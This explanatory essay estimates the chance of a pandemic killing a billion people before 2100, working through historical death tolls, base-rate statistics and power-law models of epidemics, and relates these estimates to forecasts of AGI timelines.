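# The probability of a pandemic that kills a billion people before 2100, and its consistency with AI forecasts

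## What the question asks and how such probabilities work

A billion-death pandemic is an outbreak of infectious disease that kills at least one billion people within five years. No outbreak on record has come near that count, so nobody can estimate its probability by counting past cases. Instead, people extrapolate from the death tolls of smaller pandemics, model how diseases spread, or ask forecasters. Their estimates for the rest of this century range from below 1% to 10% or more.

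Many of the people who give these probabilities also forecast AI development over the same decades. A disaster that killed one person in eight would disrupt the research and factories that AI depends on, and advanced AI could make such a disaster more or less likely. The questions are therefore how likely a billion-death pandemic is before 2100, and whether the probabilities people give for it are consistent with what they expect of AI.

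### A billion deaths in five years

The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) estimates that the world population was 8.2 billion in 2024, so a billion deaths would be about 12% of that total. UN demographers expect the population to peak at around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then decline slowly to 10.2 billion by the end of the century. At either size, a billion deaths would be a little under 10%.

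Throughout the period to 2100, a billion deaths is close to a tenth of humanity, the threshold that people who study catastrophes tend to use. *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016* (Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and colleagues, 2016) defined a global catastrophe, in the wording that ScienceAlert quoted, as an event that would kill "approximately a tenth of the world's population", or do comparable harm. A share is more practical than a count because it describes an equally severe event in 2030 and in 2090, whereas a billion deaths becomes a slightly smaller share of humanity as the population grows.

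The five-year window excludes diseases that kill steadily for generations. A disease that killed 20 million people a year would cause a billion deaths in 50 years but never meet the definition. To meet it, an outbreak would have to kill an average of 200 million people a year for five years. Ritchie and Mathieu (2023), in *How many people die and how many are born each year?*, put deaths from all causes in 2025 at 63 million, so the pandemic would have to kill more than three times that number each year on average.

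Forecasting questions that look alike can have different criteria. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), experts and superforecasters (generalists with top records on short-range questions) forecast catastrophes up to 2100. Williams, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, explains that the XPT defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of the people alive at the start of a five-year period. On the public forecasting site Metaculus, Tamay (2018), in *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%*, asked instead about a fall in population over any five years, whatever the cause.

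While the population is still growing, a test based on population decline is harder to meet than one based on a death count, because births replace some of the dead. Ritchie and Mathieu give 132 million births for 2025, which leaves net growth of 69 million a year, or about 345 million over five years. If a pandemic killed exactly a billion people over five years while births and other deaths continued at that rate, the population would fall by about 655 million, or 8%. The event would count as a billion-death pandemic and as a catastrophe by the XPT's definition, but the fall would be too small to meet the Metaculus test. Around the population peak in the 2080s, births and other deaths will roughly cancel, so the two kinds of test will give nearly the same result.

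| Test, over five years | Pandemic deaths needed at 8.2 billion people | Pandemic deaths needed at 10.3 billion people |
|---|---|---|
| One billion deaths | 1.00 billion | 1.00 billion |
| Death of 10% of the people alive at the start | 0.82 billion | 1.03 billion |
| Population 10% smaller at the end | about 1.17 billion | about 1.03 billion |

The last row is rough because births would probably drop during such a disaster, which lowers the number of deaths needed, and some of the victims would have died within the five years anyway, which raises it. Differences of this size matter when two forecasts are close together, but they would hardly explain why one person says 1% and another says 10%. It matters more that the Metaculus question counts a fall from any cause, including war, so an answer to it can only be an upper limit on the probability of a pandemic that shrinks the population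 by a tenth.

### From a yearly risk to a risk for the century

Some sources state the risk per year, others per decade or by 2100. The usual way to compare them is to convert each figure to an annual hazard, the probability that the event starts in a given year if it has not already happened.

Call the hazard h. The chance that a year passes without the event is 1 − h. If the hazard stays the same from year to year, the chance that two years pass without it is (1 − h) × (1 − h), and the chance that n years do is (1 − h) multiplied by itself n times. The event happens at least once in all the remaining cases, so its probability over the whole period is

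P = 1 − (1 − h)^n

If the hazard is 0.1% a year, the chance of getting through the 73 years from 2027 through 2099 without a billion-death pandemic is 0.999 to the 73rd power, or about 93%. The chance of such a pandemic before 2100 is therefore about 7%. A hazard ten times smaller gives 0.7%, and one ten times larger gives 52%.

Multiplying the annual risk by the number of years works nearly as well for small risks (73 × 0.1% is 7.3%), but it overstates large ones. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, estimates a 4.2% chance each year of a respiratory pandemic that kills around ten million people, a hundredth of the toll considered here. It converts this to 35% over a decade and 66% over 25 years. Multiplying 4.2% by 25 would give 105%, but a probability can't exceed 100%.

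The formula can also be rearranged to give the annual risk: h = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n). Ari Allyn-Feuer, who works on AI for drug research, and Ted Sanders, then a research engineer at OpenAI, needed this calculation in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) to estimate the risk of a severe engineered pandemic over about twenty years. One of their sources was a 2008 survey that put the chance of an engineered pandemic killing more than a billion people by 2100 at 10%. Spread evenly over 92 years, that is about 0.11% a year, or about 2.3% over twenty years. They called the assumption of constant risk "doubtless wrong, but hopefully not too wrong".

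The assumption of a constant yearly hazard is wrong because medicine improves, travel grows, and biotechnology gets cheaper, so the hazard in 2080 may differ from the hazard in 2030. When the hazard varies, the probability for the whole period is 1 minus the product of each year's chance of avoiding such a pandemic. One then cannot tell from that single figure when the danger is greatest, since the same 7% could come from risk spread evenly or from twenty bad years followed by fifty safe ones.

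The value of h usually comes from a base rate, meaning how often an event of that kind has happened in the past. Samotsvety (2024), a group of forecasters, estimated the chance of another natural pandemic within ten years, at a threshold of roughly a million deaths. They counted four in the last hundred years, or 4% a year, which the formula turns into 33.5% over the decade. The influenza of 1918 fell just outside their hundred years. Starting the count in 1918 would have given about 38%, so the result depends on the start date. A base rate is a starting estimate, and forecasters can reasonably depart from it. Using their own judgement, the six forecasters gave between 10% and 30%, with a combined figure of 22%.

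### Conditional and joint probability

A conditional probability is the chance of one thing given that another is true. A joint probability is the chance that both happen. Suppose a commuter thinks there is a 20% chance of snow tomorrow, and a 70% chance that the train will be late if it snows. The chance of both is 20% × 70%, or 14%. If trains on this line run late on 25% of all days, multiplying 20% by 25% would give 5%, which is too low because snow makes the train more likely to be late.

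Someone who accepts the 20% and the 70% has to put the overall chance of a late train tomorrow at 14% or more, because snow alone contributes that much. If they say 10%, at least one of their three numbers has to change, even if each looks sensible by itself. Forecasts are consistent when a person can hold all of them without breaking the rules of probability. Consistent forecasts can still be wrong, and the later tests of pandemic forecasts against AI forecasts can find only contradictions of this sort.

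Allyn-Feuer and Sanders listed ten things that would have to go well for a demanding form of AI to arrive by 2043, estimated the probability of each on the assumption that the earlier ones had gone well, and multiplied these conditional probabilities. Their result, 0.4%, reflects the state of AI in mid-2023 and is of historical interest only, but their treatment of war shows how the method works. They put the chance of a severe war at 40% and the chance that such a war would delay AI past 2043 at 75%, which makes the joint probability of a war that causes a delay 30%. Similarly, the chance that a pandemic delays AI is the chance that the pandemic occurs before the deadline multiplied by the chance that it causes a delay if it does.

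They also took care over what each number was conditional on. They argued that in a world already on course for very capable AI, natural pandemics should be less of a threat than they are on average, because AI would speed up countermeasures, and engineered pandemics should be more of one. A pandemic probability from a general survey is not conditional on that world, so using it in their calculation would have been a mistake.

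### Natural, accidental and deliberate pandemics

A natural pandemic comes from a pathogen, a disease-causing organism or virus, that people did not modify. An engineered pandemic comes from one that people modified or built. Many surveys draw this distinction, which does not depend on how the pathogen got out. Either kind can escape from a laboratory by accident or be released on purpose. Japan, for example, used unmodified pathogens as weapons against China in the Second World War, decades before genetic engineering existed. Under this distinction, even a pandemic caused by the deliberate release of an unmodified pathogen would count as "natural".

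According to Williams, one set of XPT questions separated genetically engineered pathogens from all others, and another covered laboratory escapes and the use of biological weapons by states and other groups. Because the origin of an outbreak can stay in dispute for years, the organisers planned to score escapes in fractions. If a panel of experts gave a 30% chance that an outbreak came from a laboratory, the outbreak would count as 0.3 of an escape.

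Forecasters can compute a base rate for natural pandemics from a long record, though the record is poor in places. For most of the XPT's questions about biological weapons, forecasters who counted only actual cases of the required size found none, so they started from a base rate of zero. That zero is weak evidence about a technology that is still changing, so estimates for engineered pandemics depend much more on judgement.

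If natural and engineered pandemics are independent, the chance of escaping both is the chance of escaping one multiplied by the chance of escaping the other. Subtracting that from 100% gives the chance of at least one. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave a 95% chance that natural pandemics would not delay AI past their deadline, and the same for engineered ones. That makes about a 90% chance that neither would cause such a delay, and about a 10% chance that at least one would. Adding the two 5% risks gives almost the same answer because both are small.

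### AGI and the years before it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work that people do. Forecasts define AGI differently, and a stricter definition means a later date. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote for an essay contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy, which defined AGI as AI that people could quickly train to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks at about the cost of human labour or less. They read this as requiring systems already at work on a large scale, with cheap and capable robots for the physical tasks. A system that matched the best human minds at enormous expense would not meet their definition, though it would meet many others.

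The date of a pandemic matters because it can delay AGI only if it happens first. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders list ways a severe pandemic could do so, including an economic depression, less investment in chip factories, disrupted supply chains, the deaths of key researchers and lower productivity among the surviving researchers. The pre-AGI window is the time between now and AGI. At a hazard of 0.1% a year, the chance of a billion-death pandemic is 1% over a ten-year window and 3% over a thirty-year window. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders advised readers who expected AGI within five or ten years to cut their estimates of delay substantially. They also excluded any pandemic that an AGI might release, because AGI would already have arrived.

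The date also matters because the hazard may change once AGI exists. It could fall if AI makes vaccines and detection much faster, or rise if AI helps people build pathogens. Suppose, for illustration, that AGI arrives after ten years at a hazard of 0.1% a year. The total for the 73 years is about 4% if the hazard then halves and nearly 13% if it doubles, with the first ten years contributing 1% in either case. So someone who expects AGI within ten years and gives 10% for a billion-death pandemic before 2100 is mostly forecasting a world that already has AGI, unless they think nearly all the danger lies in the next few years.

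## What past pandemics killed

The deadliest pandemics on record killed tens of millions of people, several of them when the world's population was only a few hundred million. One of them may have killed as large a share of the people then alive as a billion deaths would today. To match that severity, a pandemic must have killed at least 12% of humanity in its worst five years.

A pandemic that killed 12% of the world's population would have killed about 24 million people in the sixth century, when roughly 200 million were alive, about 57 million in the 1340s and about 220 million in 1918. Nobody registered deaths systematically in the first two periods, and even for 1918 the published death tolls differ by a factor of nearly six.

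### The Justinianic plague

Plague reached the Mediterranean in about 541, under the Roman emperor Justinian, and kept returning until about 750. *Modeling the Justinianic Plague* (White and Mordechai, 2020) describes a "maximalist" view among historians that the plague killed between a quarter and half of the Eastern Roman Empire's people, or 15 to 100 million, in its first few years. That range can't describe the empire alone, because 15 million deaths would be a quarter of 60 million people, while 100 million would be half of 200 million, roughly everyone then alive. The upper figure must include other regions, later waves or both.

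Estimates for the first wave alone are lower. *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse* cites Luke Muehlhauser's estimate that the plague killed 20% of the empire's population between 541 and 544, or about 5.6 million people. That is close to 3% of humanity, the same share that CuencaHighLife's *To understand pandemics, it is important to consider history's worst-case scenarios* gives for the first three years. But Muehlhauser took the death rate from Constantinople, the capital and a crowded port, which may well have lost a larger share of its people than the countryside did. *What was the deadliest natural catastrophe* (2023), on the What We Owe the Future website, gives a best estimate of 0.6% to 4.4% of the world's population and a highest figure of 24%. The highest figure would mean nearly 50 million deaths, more than the empire's entire population of 28 million implied by Muehlhauser's numbers.

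Mordechai and colleagues (2019), in *The Justinianic Plague*, think that even the usual estimate, that the plague killed a quarter to half of the population, is exaggerated. They examined written accounts, laws, coins, papyri, inscriptions, pollen, ancient DNA and burials. The sudden loss of a quarter of the population should have left evidence in several of these, but they found no clear sign of it. They believe historians based the high death tolls on a small selection of texts.

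The Cambridge historian Peter Sarris replied in a university summary that Informed Comment (2021) reprinted as *Pandemic History*. He objects to studies that searched ancient literature for mentions of plague and treated a low percentage as proof that it mattered little. He gives more weight to the fact that Procopius, an eyewitness, interrupted a long military history to describe the plague. He also points to a burst of laws between 542 and 545, including measures to support bankers and to stop workers from demanding higher wages. Wage controls are good evidence that labour had become scarce, but they can't show whether a tenth or half of the workers had died.

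White and Mordechai instead simulated an outbreak in Constantinople, assuming 500,000 inhabitants. Eyewitness accounts suggest that about half of them died. Models in which rats and fleas carried the disease could produce a toll that high or higher, but the simulated outbreaks ended sooner than the four months Procopius describes. The results also depended so heavily on the assumptions that White and Mordechai expect different cities to have fared very differently. Some clearly did badly, including Jerash in present-day Jordan, where survivors filled a disused hippodrome with hundreds of bodies within days. Smithsonian magazine's *Dead Bodies Filled a Mass Grave* puts the city's losses at about half of its 20,000 people.

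The Justinianic plague killed at least 12% of humanity only if the empire was large and the mortality extreme. If half the empire died, the deaths would amount to 15% of the world's population if the empire had 60 million people, but only 7% if it had 28 million. Historians still disagree about whether even a quarter of the empire died, so the plague very probably killed less than 12% of humanity.

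### The Black Death

The Black Death was a later pandemic of the same disease. It crossed Europe between 1347 and 1352, and the Islamic Law Blog (2020) dates it to 1347–1351 in the Middle East, so nearly all the deaths occurred within about five years.

According to the encyclopedia article *Black Death*, the plague killed 30% to 60% of Europe's population. A timeline by the statistics site Our World in Data gives 50% to 60%, or about 50 million people. Asimov Press reports that the economists Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama found a lower average of 38.75% for Western Europe, using data that other researchers had compiled from more than a hundred cities.

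CuencaHighLife puts the global death toll at 5% to 14% of the world's population. What We Owe the Future gives a best estimate of 10% and a high estimate of 44%, the latter equal to about 200 million deaths. According to the encyclopedia article, world population may have fallen from about 475 million to between 350 and 375 million in the fourteenth century, a drop of 21% to 26%. That century also included a great famine and further outbreaks of plague, so the drop can't be used as the death toll for the 1340s.

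With 475 million people alive, 12% of the world's population was 57 million. If 50 million Europeans died, reaching that threshold required seven million more deaths elsewhere. The same encyclopedia article puts losses in the Middle East at about a third, so a population of 21 million there would account for the seven million. On these figures, the Black Death killed at least 12% of the world's population even if no one died in India or China.

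The figure of 50 million for Europe is disputed. Historians have good records for parts of England, France, Italy and the Netherlands, and many have applied the death rates from those areas to places with almost no records. *Palaeoecological data indicates land-use changes across Europe* (Izdebski, Guzowski and colleagues, 2022) used pollen to test whether that practice was sound. Medieval farming depended on human labour, so if half the people in a region died, its fields should have shrunk and forest should have grown back. Cereal pollen in the mud of lakes and wetlands would then decline, and pollen from the trees and shrubs that colonise abandoned land would increase.

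The pollen study used 1,634 samples from 261 sites in 19 present-day countries, grouped into 21 historical regions, to compare the century before the Black Death with the century after it. It first tested the method on Sweden, where historians expected a decline in farming, and Poland, where they expected growth, and the pollen matched tax records in both. Across Europe, farming contracted sharply in parts of Scandinavia, France, western Germany, Greece and central Italy, but held steady or grew in much of central and eastern Europe, in Ireland and in parts of Iberia.

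The historian John Aberth still thinks that about half of Europe died. In remarks quoted by PBH Network's *New Study Suggests That The Black Death Wasn't Nearly As Devastating*, he argues that trade, travel and migration connected regions too closely for one to escape while its neighbours suffered. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because Izdebski and colleagues can point to north-western Italy, which did not depend on overseas grain and where plague hardly spread, even though other Italian ports passed it on. The pollen evidence also has weaknesses, and nobody has a way to convert it into a number of deaths. The samples are on average 58 years apart, and England and the Low Countries were left out because they had too few suitable sites. Survivors also tended to leave poor land for better soil, which would keep the best fields under cultivation even after heavy losses.

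Even so, the study makes a uniform 50% death rate hard to defend. Suppose half of Europe's 100 million people lived in regions that lost 50%, and the other half in regions that lost 10%. Europe's toll would then be 30 million, or 6% of humanity, and another 27 million people would have had to die elsewhere for the pandemic to reach the bar. It is unclear whether that many died in Asia and Africa. Historians have only recently begun to study the pandemic in sub-Saharan Africa and East Asia, and Izdebski and colleagues warn that some existing estimates for those continents use European death rates.

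The Black Death is the only pandemic that could plausibly have killed 12% of the world's population. The chance that it did seems to be about one in three, because 12% is towards the top of the 5% to 14% range and above the best estimate of 10%. The chance that it met the XPT's 10% threshold is closer to even.

### The Americas after 1492

European ships brought smallpox, measles, influenza and other diseases to the Americas, where people had never been exposed to them. Koch, Brierley and colleagues (2019), in *Earth system impacts of the European arrival and Great Dying*, estimate that the population of the Americas fell from 60.5 million in 1492 to about six million in 1600, a loss of 54.5 million, or 90%. The world had 450 to 500 million people around 1500, so the loss was 11% to 12% of humanity.

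One estimate of the population of the Americas in 1492 draws on 119 published regional estimates. It combines every estimate for one region with every estimate for the others and adds up each combination. The middle half of the totals runs from 44.8 to 78.2 million, which implies a loss of 39.0 to 72.4 million people. The method does not weight the regional estimates by quality, so discredited figures count as much as careful ones. An often-quoted earlier total for 1492 is about 40 million, but some scholars in the early and mid-twentieth century put it far lower, and another estimate reached 112 million. Published estimates of the share of the population lost run from about 30% to 95%. Our World in Data lists 48 million deaths for the same period.

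The 54.5 million is also a fall in population rather than a death toll. Several generations were born and died in that century, and war, slavery and famine killed many people or kept them from having children. Koch and colleagues consider epidemics the main cause, and they show how losses could reach 90% or more even though no single disease killed close to that share. They list at least eight major diseases. If each killed 30% of the people still alive when it arrived, about 6% of the original population (0.7⁸) would survive all eight.

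The event fails the five-year test because the diseases came in waves over more than a century. The smallpox epidemic of 1520 killed an estimated 30% to 50% of the people of Mexico, perhaps six to ten million out of about 20 million. That was about 1% to 2% of the world's population. To kill 12% of humanity within five years, disease would have had to kill nearly nine in ten people on both continents.

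### From 1918 to COVID-19

Estimates of deaths from the 1918 influenza rose from about 21.5 million in the 1920s to between 24.7 and 39.3 million in 1991. In *Updating the accounts* (2002), Johnson and Mueller raised the figure to around 50 million and thought the true toll might be as high as 100 million, because many places recorded deaths badly or not at all. According to Our World in Data's *The Spanish flu* (2020), 50 million was 2.7% of the world's population and 100 million would have been 5.4%.

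In *Reassessing the Global Mortality Burden of the 1918 Influenza Pandemic* (2018), Spreeuwenberg, Kroneman and Paget estimated that the pandemic killed 17.4 million people, just under 1% of humanity, reversing the upward trend in estimates. They compared total deaths in 1918 and 1919 with deaths in the years on either side, for ten age groups in 14 countries. After correcting for war and long-term changes in mortality, they applied the average excess to the whole world. India had by far the highest excess mortality in their data. A world toll of 50 million would mean the average country did about as badly as India, and a toll of 100 million would mean India did better than average. They concluded that totals above 25 million are unrealistic.

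The 14 countries that Spreeuwenberg and colleagues studied held only about a fifth of the world's people, and most were in Europe. If death rates in the unrecorded parts of Africa and Asia were closer to India's than to Sweden's, their estimate of 17.4 million deaths is too low. They reply that India's extra deaths did not closely match the pattern of influenza. Deaths there were also above normal outside the pandemic's peak months, and they rose among small children and old people as well as young adults. The argument is reasonable, but famine and other diseases probably also weakened people whom influenza then killed. The dispute does not affect the 12% test, because even 100 million deaths would be less than half the number needed.

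HIV/AIDS has killed many people, but slowly. The forecaster Cambeiro notes in *What Comes After COVID* that it killed more than 20 million people, but never that many within three years. UNAIDS, the United Nations programme on the disease, now estimates the total at more than 40 million over four decades, with a peak of about two million deaths a year in the mid-2000s. The worst five years therefore killed about ten million people, or 0.15% of humanity.

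The best measure of COVID-19's death toll is excess deaths, meaning deaths from all causes beyond the number expected without the pandemic. The World Health Organization had recorded 6.7 million confirmed deaths by the end of 2022, while *The Economist* estimated 20.3 million excess deaths, as Cambeiro reports. Neatorama's *Comparing the Death Tolls of Historical Pandemics* (2024) gives a later figure of 27 million, about 0.3% of the world's population, with nearly all the deaths occurring within five years. A pandemic would have to kill 37 times as many people to reach a billion.

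| Event | Estimated deaths | Share of humanity, whole event | Share in the worst five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justinianic plague, first wave | 5.6 million; 15 to 100 million on the maximalist view | about 0.6–4.4% | about the same |
| Black Death | 30 to 50 million in Europe; unknown elsewhere | 5–14% | nearly the same |
| Epidemics in the Americas, 1492–1600 | 39 to 72 million | 11–12% for the central estimate | perhaps 1–2% |
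| Influenza of 1918 | 17 to 100 million | 1–5.4% | the same |
| HIV/AIDS | more than 40 million | about 0.6% | about 0.15% |
| COVID-19 | 20 to 27 million | about 0.3% | about 0.3% |

The Antonine Plague of the second century also often appears in such lists. *Comparative SIR/SEIR modeling of the Antonine Plague in Rome* suggests that it raised mortality in the city of Rome by no more than about 7% over the normal level, which would put it far below the bar.

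### A base rate from the count

The last 2,000 years therefore contain either one pandemic of the required severity or none. Dividing one event by 2,000 years gives a hazard of 0.05% a year, or about 3.6% over the 73 years from 2027 through 2099. If the count is zero, the same method gives a probability of zero, which is clearly too low.

Statisticians get around this by treating the yearly rate as unknown. They consider every possible rate, give each one a weight before looking at the record, and then adjust the weights according to how well each rate explains what happened. A common choice of starting weights is the Jeffreys prior, which in this case has the effect of adding half an event to the count. After n events in T years, the chance of at least one more in the next t years is

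P = 1 − (T / (T + t))^(n + 0.5)

The formula can be understood by treating the record and the future as one period of T + t years. An event placed at random in this period falls in the past with probability T / (T + t). Raising that fraction to the power n + 0.5 gives the probability that "n and a half" such events would all fall in the past. Subtracting the result from 1 gives the probability of at least one event in the future.

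If the Black Death counts, n is 1 and T is 2,000. The fraction is 2,000 / 2,073, or 0.965. Raised to the power 1.5, it becomes 0.948, so on this reading of history the chance of a billion-death pandemic before 2100 is about 5%.

| Reading of the record | Events (n) | Years (T) | Chance from 2027 through 2099 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black Death and Justinianic plague both count | 2 | 2,000 | 9% |
| Only the Black Death counts | 1 | 2,000 | 5% |
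| Nothing counts | 0 | 2,000 | 2% |
| Nothing counts, starting around 1500 | 0 | 500 | 7% |
| Nothing counts, starting in 1900 | 0 | 126 | 20% |

The last two rows give a higher risk than a record with one such pandemic, even though their own records contain none. Five hundred years without one is weak evidence about something that might happen once in a thousand years, and 126 years is weaker still. With n at zero, the whole estimate comes from the half event that the prior adds, and that half event matters more when the record is shorter. The 20% is therefore not a finding about modern pandemics.

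If the natural hazard had been 1% a year since 1500, the chance of getting through 500 years without such a pandemic would have been under 1%. At 0.1% a year, it would have been 61%. The record is therefore strong evidence against a natural hazard near 1% a year, but it can hardly distinguish a 2% risk for the rest of the century from a 7% one.

The 2,000-year readings use the most evidence. Records for much of the world are thin before 1500, but a pandemic that killed one person in eight would probably have left traces in the histories of Europe or China. The estimate is 5% if the Black Death met the test and 2% if it didn't, ignoring the slight possibility that the Justinianic plague did. If the Black Death had a one-in-three chance of meeting the test, the weighted average is about 3%. If the chance was one in two, which suits the 10% threshold better, the average is about 3.5%.

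### Reasons to move off the count

A base rate from the past 2,000 years assumes that the next 73 will resemble them, but they will differ in at least one respect, because doctors can now treat plague, the disease behind the only serious candidate. In one set of cases from before antibiotics, which White and Mordechai use for their models, 66% of plague patients died. Antibiotics have since lowered that rate, and better housing and hygiene keep rats and fleas away from most people. Most victims of the 1918 influenza probably died of the bacterial pneumonia that followed it, according to research cited by Our World in Data, at a time when antibiotics did not exist and a large share of the world was undernourished.

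Viruses are harder to treat than bacteria because no antiviral drug works against viruses in general, as some antibiotics do against bacteria. Viruses caused 11 of the 12 pandemics, epidemics and smaller outbreaks since 1900 that Cambeiro lists. Vaccines can now be developed faster, however. The United States authorised its first COVID-19 vaccine 326 days after its first confirmed case, and COVID-19 vaccines probably saved nearly 20 million lives worldwide by the end of 2021. A vaccine on that schedule would help greatly in a pandemic that lasted five years, but much less if most of the deaths came in the first year.

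The disaster in the Americas depended on tens of millions of people having no history of exposure to a whole set of common diseases. No population that large is so isolated today, so a repeat in that form is close to impossible. But almost no one would have immunity to a truly new pathogen. Koch and colleagues also report that war, forced labour, failed harvests and a lack of people to nurse the sick made the epidemics deadlier. Very high mortality could do some of the same damage to a modern society, though that society would start from a far better position.

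Faster travel raises the risk, especially because only deaths within five years count. The Black Death took years to cross Europe and the epidemics in the Americas took generations, while an infected passenger can now reach another continent in a day. But by 1918, steamships and railways were already fast enough to carry influenza around the world within months. Spreeuwenberg and colleagues found the timing of the waves in the 1918 and 2009 influenza pandemics "surprisingly similar", except that the 2009 virus reached the southern hemisphere sooner. Most of the increase in risk from travel had therefore probably happened by 1918, and a 2,000-year average doesn't capture it because most of those years came before the increase.

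Population growth matters less than one might expect because the test is the share of people killed. Eight billion people give a virus more opportunities to cross from animals than 500 million did, but a pandemic must also kill many more of them to reach the same share. The population's age could matter more. COVID-19 was most dangerous to old people, and there are now far more of them. The 1918 influenza hit young adults hard and largely spared people in their sixties and seventies, probably because an earlier pandemic had left them with some immunity. An older population is more vulnerable to a disease like COVID-19 and perhaps less vulnerable to one like the 1918 influenza.

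Cambeiro is one of the few people to have put numbers on these adjustments, estimating the probability of a pandemic that kills more than 20 million people within three years. Two events since 1900, the 1918 influenza and COVID-19, gave a starting estimate of 16% for the decade from 2023 to 2032. Cambeiro lowered this to 13% for better sanitation and general health, 10% for quick detection and vaccines, 8.5% for better medical care, and 7.5% for masks and distancing. Cambeiro then raised it to 12% for laboratory accidents, 16% for cheaper biotechnology, 18% for closer contact with animals, and 19% for air travel.

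The starting estimate is sensitive to which death tolls are used. Spreeuwenberg and colleagues estimate that the 1918 influenza killed fewer than 20 million people, which would put it below the threshold and halve the base rate. COVID-19 only just exceeded the threshold on the figure Cambeiro used. The adjustments are also one person's judgement, in which medicine and public health reduce the estimate by about half, and laboratories and biotechnology account for most of the later increase. Without the increases for laboratories and biotechnology, the same reasoning would leave natural pandemics at 9% to 10.5%, about a third to two fifths below the starting estimate.

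A similar reduction would lower the 3% from the long count to about 2% for natural pandemics. It may not apply as well here, because Cambeiro was considering much smaller pandemics, and vaccines, hospitals and distancing would have largely failed to stop a disease that killed a billion people. Distributions fitted to many past epidemics use information from the smaller ones that a count of zero or one leaves out.

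## Statistical models fitted to past epidemics

At most one pandemic in history has killed a share of the world's population equivalent to a billion people today, but there have been hundreds of smaller epidemics. The frequency of epidemics falls fairly regularly as their size grows, so analysts can fit a curve to epidemics of all sizes and extend it to sizes that nobody has observed. This works only if the very largest epidemics follow the same pattern as the rest.

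Most of the disagreement is about the tail, the far end of the curve. Adult heights have a thin tail, since people over two metres are uncommon and nobody is three metres tall. Epidemic sizes vary much more. Many analysts describe them with a power law, under which doubling the death toll always divides the probability by the same factor, whether the toll starts at ten thousand or a hundred million. A power law has a fat tail, so it leaves a real chance of events several times worse than the worst on record.

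### Four centuries of epidemics on one curve

The most thorough fit is in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (Marani, Katul and colleagues, 2021). The paper starts with 476 epidemics from 1600 onwards and excludes any that were still going on, such as HIV/AIDS and COVID-19. To study how epidemics unfold without medical intervention, it also excludes any that vaccines or effective treatments had ended, which led to dropping everything after 1945. These exclusions left 395 epidemics.

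They measured each epidemic by its intensity, which is the number of deaths divided by the world population at the start and by the duration in years. For the 1918 influenza they used 32 million deaths over three years and a world population of nearly 1.9 billion, which gives an intensity of 5.7 deaths per thousand people per year.

Only 182 of the 395 epidemics have a known death toll and duration. Another 108 killed fewer than 10,000 people, and for the remaining 105 nobody knows the toll. Marani and colleagues set a threshold of 0.001 deaths per thousand per year, equal to about 8,000 deaths a year today, and judged that 244 epidemics fell below it. To the other 151 they fitted a generalized Pareto distribution, a curve that statisticians often use for values above a high threshold. The probability that an epidemic, once it occurs, has an intensity of at least i is

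H(i) = 0.38 × (1 + 1.40 × (i − 0.001) / 0.0113)^(−1/1.40)

The value 0.38 is the share of epidemics above the threshold, and 0.0113 sets the scale. The shape parameter, 1.40, determines how fat the tail is. At high intensities the curve becomes a power law with an exponent of −1/1.40, or −0.71, so an epidemic ten times as intense is about a fifth as likely. For the intensity of the 1918 pandemic, the formula gives 0.0035, or one epidemic in 285.

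Turning this into a yearly risk requires the number of epidemics per year, which has ranged from 0.4 to 3.6 since 1600, according to a conference abstract by Marani and colleagues on the same data. They assumed that only this number has varied, and that the mix of mild and severe epidemics has stayed the same. If P(i) is the chance that a single epidemic stays below intensity i, the chance that all n epidemics in a year stay below it is P(i)^n. They averaged this probability over the years in each twenty-year period.

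*Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics* (Glennerster, Snyder and Tan, 2023) bases its estimate of present risk on the years 2000 to 2019. Thirteen of those years had no epidemic above the detection limit and seven had one. Multiplying that frequency (7/20) by the 0.0035 probability that such an epidemic is at least as intense as the 1918 pandemic gives a yearly chance of about 0.12%, or once in roughly 800 years.

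Marani and colleagues' own estimate is once in 877 years, with a 95% interval of 730 to 1,081 years. Older summaries often give 400 years, the number in the original version of their paper. *Correction for Marani et al., Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (2023) revised that number, more than halving the estimated risk. The data page, *A Global Epidemics Dataset (1500-2020)* (2021), explains that the original code contained an error.

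The yearly risk was much higher in the past. For 1918, the corrected model gives an expected interval of 181 years between epidemics as intense as that year's influenza, because epidemics of all sizes were more frequent then. The risk could rise again. Other researchers have found that new diseases emerged increasingly often between 1940 and 2000, partly because people changed the environments of the animals that carry them. Marani and colleagues estimate that if the rate of emergence tripled, an epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza would occur about every 292 years (127 before the correction).

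### Extending the curve to a billion deaths

Marani and colleagues did not estimate the chance of a billion deaths, but their curve can be extended that far. A billion deaths among 8.2 billion people is 122 per thousand. If the deaths are spread over five years, the intensity is about 24 per thousand per year, 4.3 times that of 1918. Under the power law, the yearly probability is then

(1/877) × 4.3^(−0.71) ≈ 0.04%

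A pandemic that kills a billion people would occur about once in 2,500 years, and the chance of at least one from 2027 through 2099 is about 3%. If all the deaths occur in one year, the intensity is 122 deaths per thousand people, 21 times that of the 1918 pandemic, and the chance before 2100 is about 1%.

| Time taken to kill a billion people | Deaths per thousand per year | Chance from 2027 through 2099 | Chance if disease emergence triples now |
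|---|---|---|---|
| Five years | 24 | 3% | 8% |
| Three years | 41 | 2% | 6% |
| One year | 122 | 1% | 3% |

Duration matters because the curve describes deaths per year, while a billion-death pandemic is defined by total deaths. Any pandemic that kills a billion people and ends within five years must have an average intensity of at least 24 deaths per thousand people per year, so the probability of such a pandemic from the curve is at most 3%. The real figure should be lower, since some epidemics of that intensity would end after a year or two with 200 to 400 million dead. The one-year figure of 1% is a lower limit, because any epidemic that kills 122 people per thousand per year and lasts at least a year would meet the definition. Where the probability falls between 1% and 3% depends on how long extremely intense epidemics last, and there are no examples to measure.

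Someone who used the uncorrected paper would get about 6% for the five-year version and 2% for the one-year version.

The published 95% interval understates the uncertainty in these numbers. Applying the same calculation to that interval would give a five-year figure between 2.4% and 3.5%. But Marani and colleagues obtained the interval by randomly changing each historical record by up to 50%, which mainly tests the effect of poor records. The present-day rate is based on seven epidemics in twenty years. With the same underlying risk, chance alone could easily have produced as few as three or as many as fourteen, which would move the 3% figure to somewhere between 1% and 6%.

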